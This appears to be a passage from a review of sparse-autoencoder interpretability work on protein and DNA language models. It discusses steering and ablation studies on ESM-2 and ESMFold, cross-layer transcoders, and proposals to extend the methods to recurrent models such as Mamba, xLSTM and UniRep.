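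Other steering results are harder to interpret. Adams and colleagues increased the activation of family-specific features in ESM-2 and found that the sequence changed least at evolutionarily conserved positions. The model is usually most certain at these positions too, so a random perturbation of the same size might also affect them least. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies steering to ESM2-3B, the language model inside the structure predictor ESMFold, where the effect of changing a feature can be traced to the predicted fold.

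Simpler methods can steer text models better than SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a test of making a chatbot answer in a chosen language, in which steering with the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and steering with an SAE scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone. The same comparison would be easy to make for proteins. For the collagen test, it would mean subtracting the average activations at other glycines from those at collagen glycines and steering with the result.

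Even successful steering can give a wrong picture of how the unmodified model works. The survey describes a case in which an intervention changed the answer as predicted, but by activating a pathway that the model normally left unused.

Ablation avoids some of this because it removes activity that was already there. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights of two text models to predict which word a feature promotes, then set the feature to zero. In 88% to 100% of pairs, this changed the word's score more than removing a comparable feature did. They regard labels read from activations as correlational, since one cannot tell from such labels what happens when the feature is switched off. Their approach could also be applied to protein models, with the 20 amino acids in place of a vocabulary of words.

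Two studies link features to outcomes that matter more to biologists. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. Proteins had lost more function when a mutation pushed labelled features below normal activation at more positions. Harmful mutations probably disturb many activations at once, so the same count for unlabelled features would be a useful control.

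In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder on all layers of ESM-2 together, rather than on a single layer. A transcoder is related to an SAE, but it learns to reproduce what part of the network computes. Theirs recovered 82% to 89% of the model's original performance at classifying families and predicting function. The remaining 11% to 18% directly measures how much of the model's ability the features leave out, which activation maps and annotation matches don't measure.

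### Recurrent and state-space models

The biological dictionaries described above come from Transformers, the closely related networks in Boltz-1 and Boltz-2, and Evo 2, which combines long convolutions with attention. None comes from a model that reads a sequence letter by letter and carries a state forward. Such models are in use again, including Mamba, a state-space model whose updates depend on the current input, and xLSTM, a revised and enlarged LSTM. Researchers have trained versions of both on DNA and protein, and have trained SAEs on Mamba models of text.

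An SAE needs only a vector for each position, so it can be trained on hidden states. An LSTM has both a hidden state and a cell state at each position, so the researcher has to choose which to use. Every position in ESM-2 has access to the whole protein, so a feature can be active on the first letter of a helix because of the letters that follow. In a model that reads in one direction, feature tracks would probably have the same reading lag and long tails as maps of single units. Researchers could measure the lag by planting motifs at known positions before comparing the tracks with annotations.

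UniRep would be a convenient model to start with. An SAE trained on its 1,900 hidden units could show whether a feature tracks helices more clearly than unit 341, which does so only weakly. The feature and the unit could be compared directly on the SCOP proteins that Alley and colleagues used.
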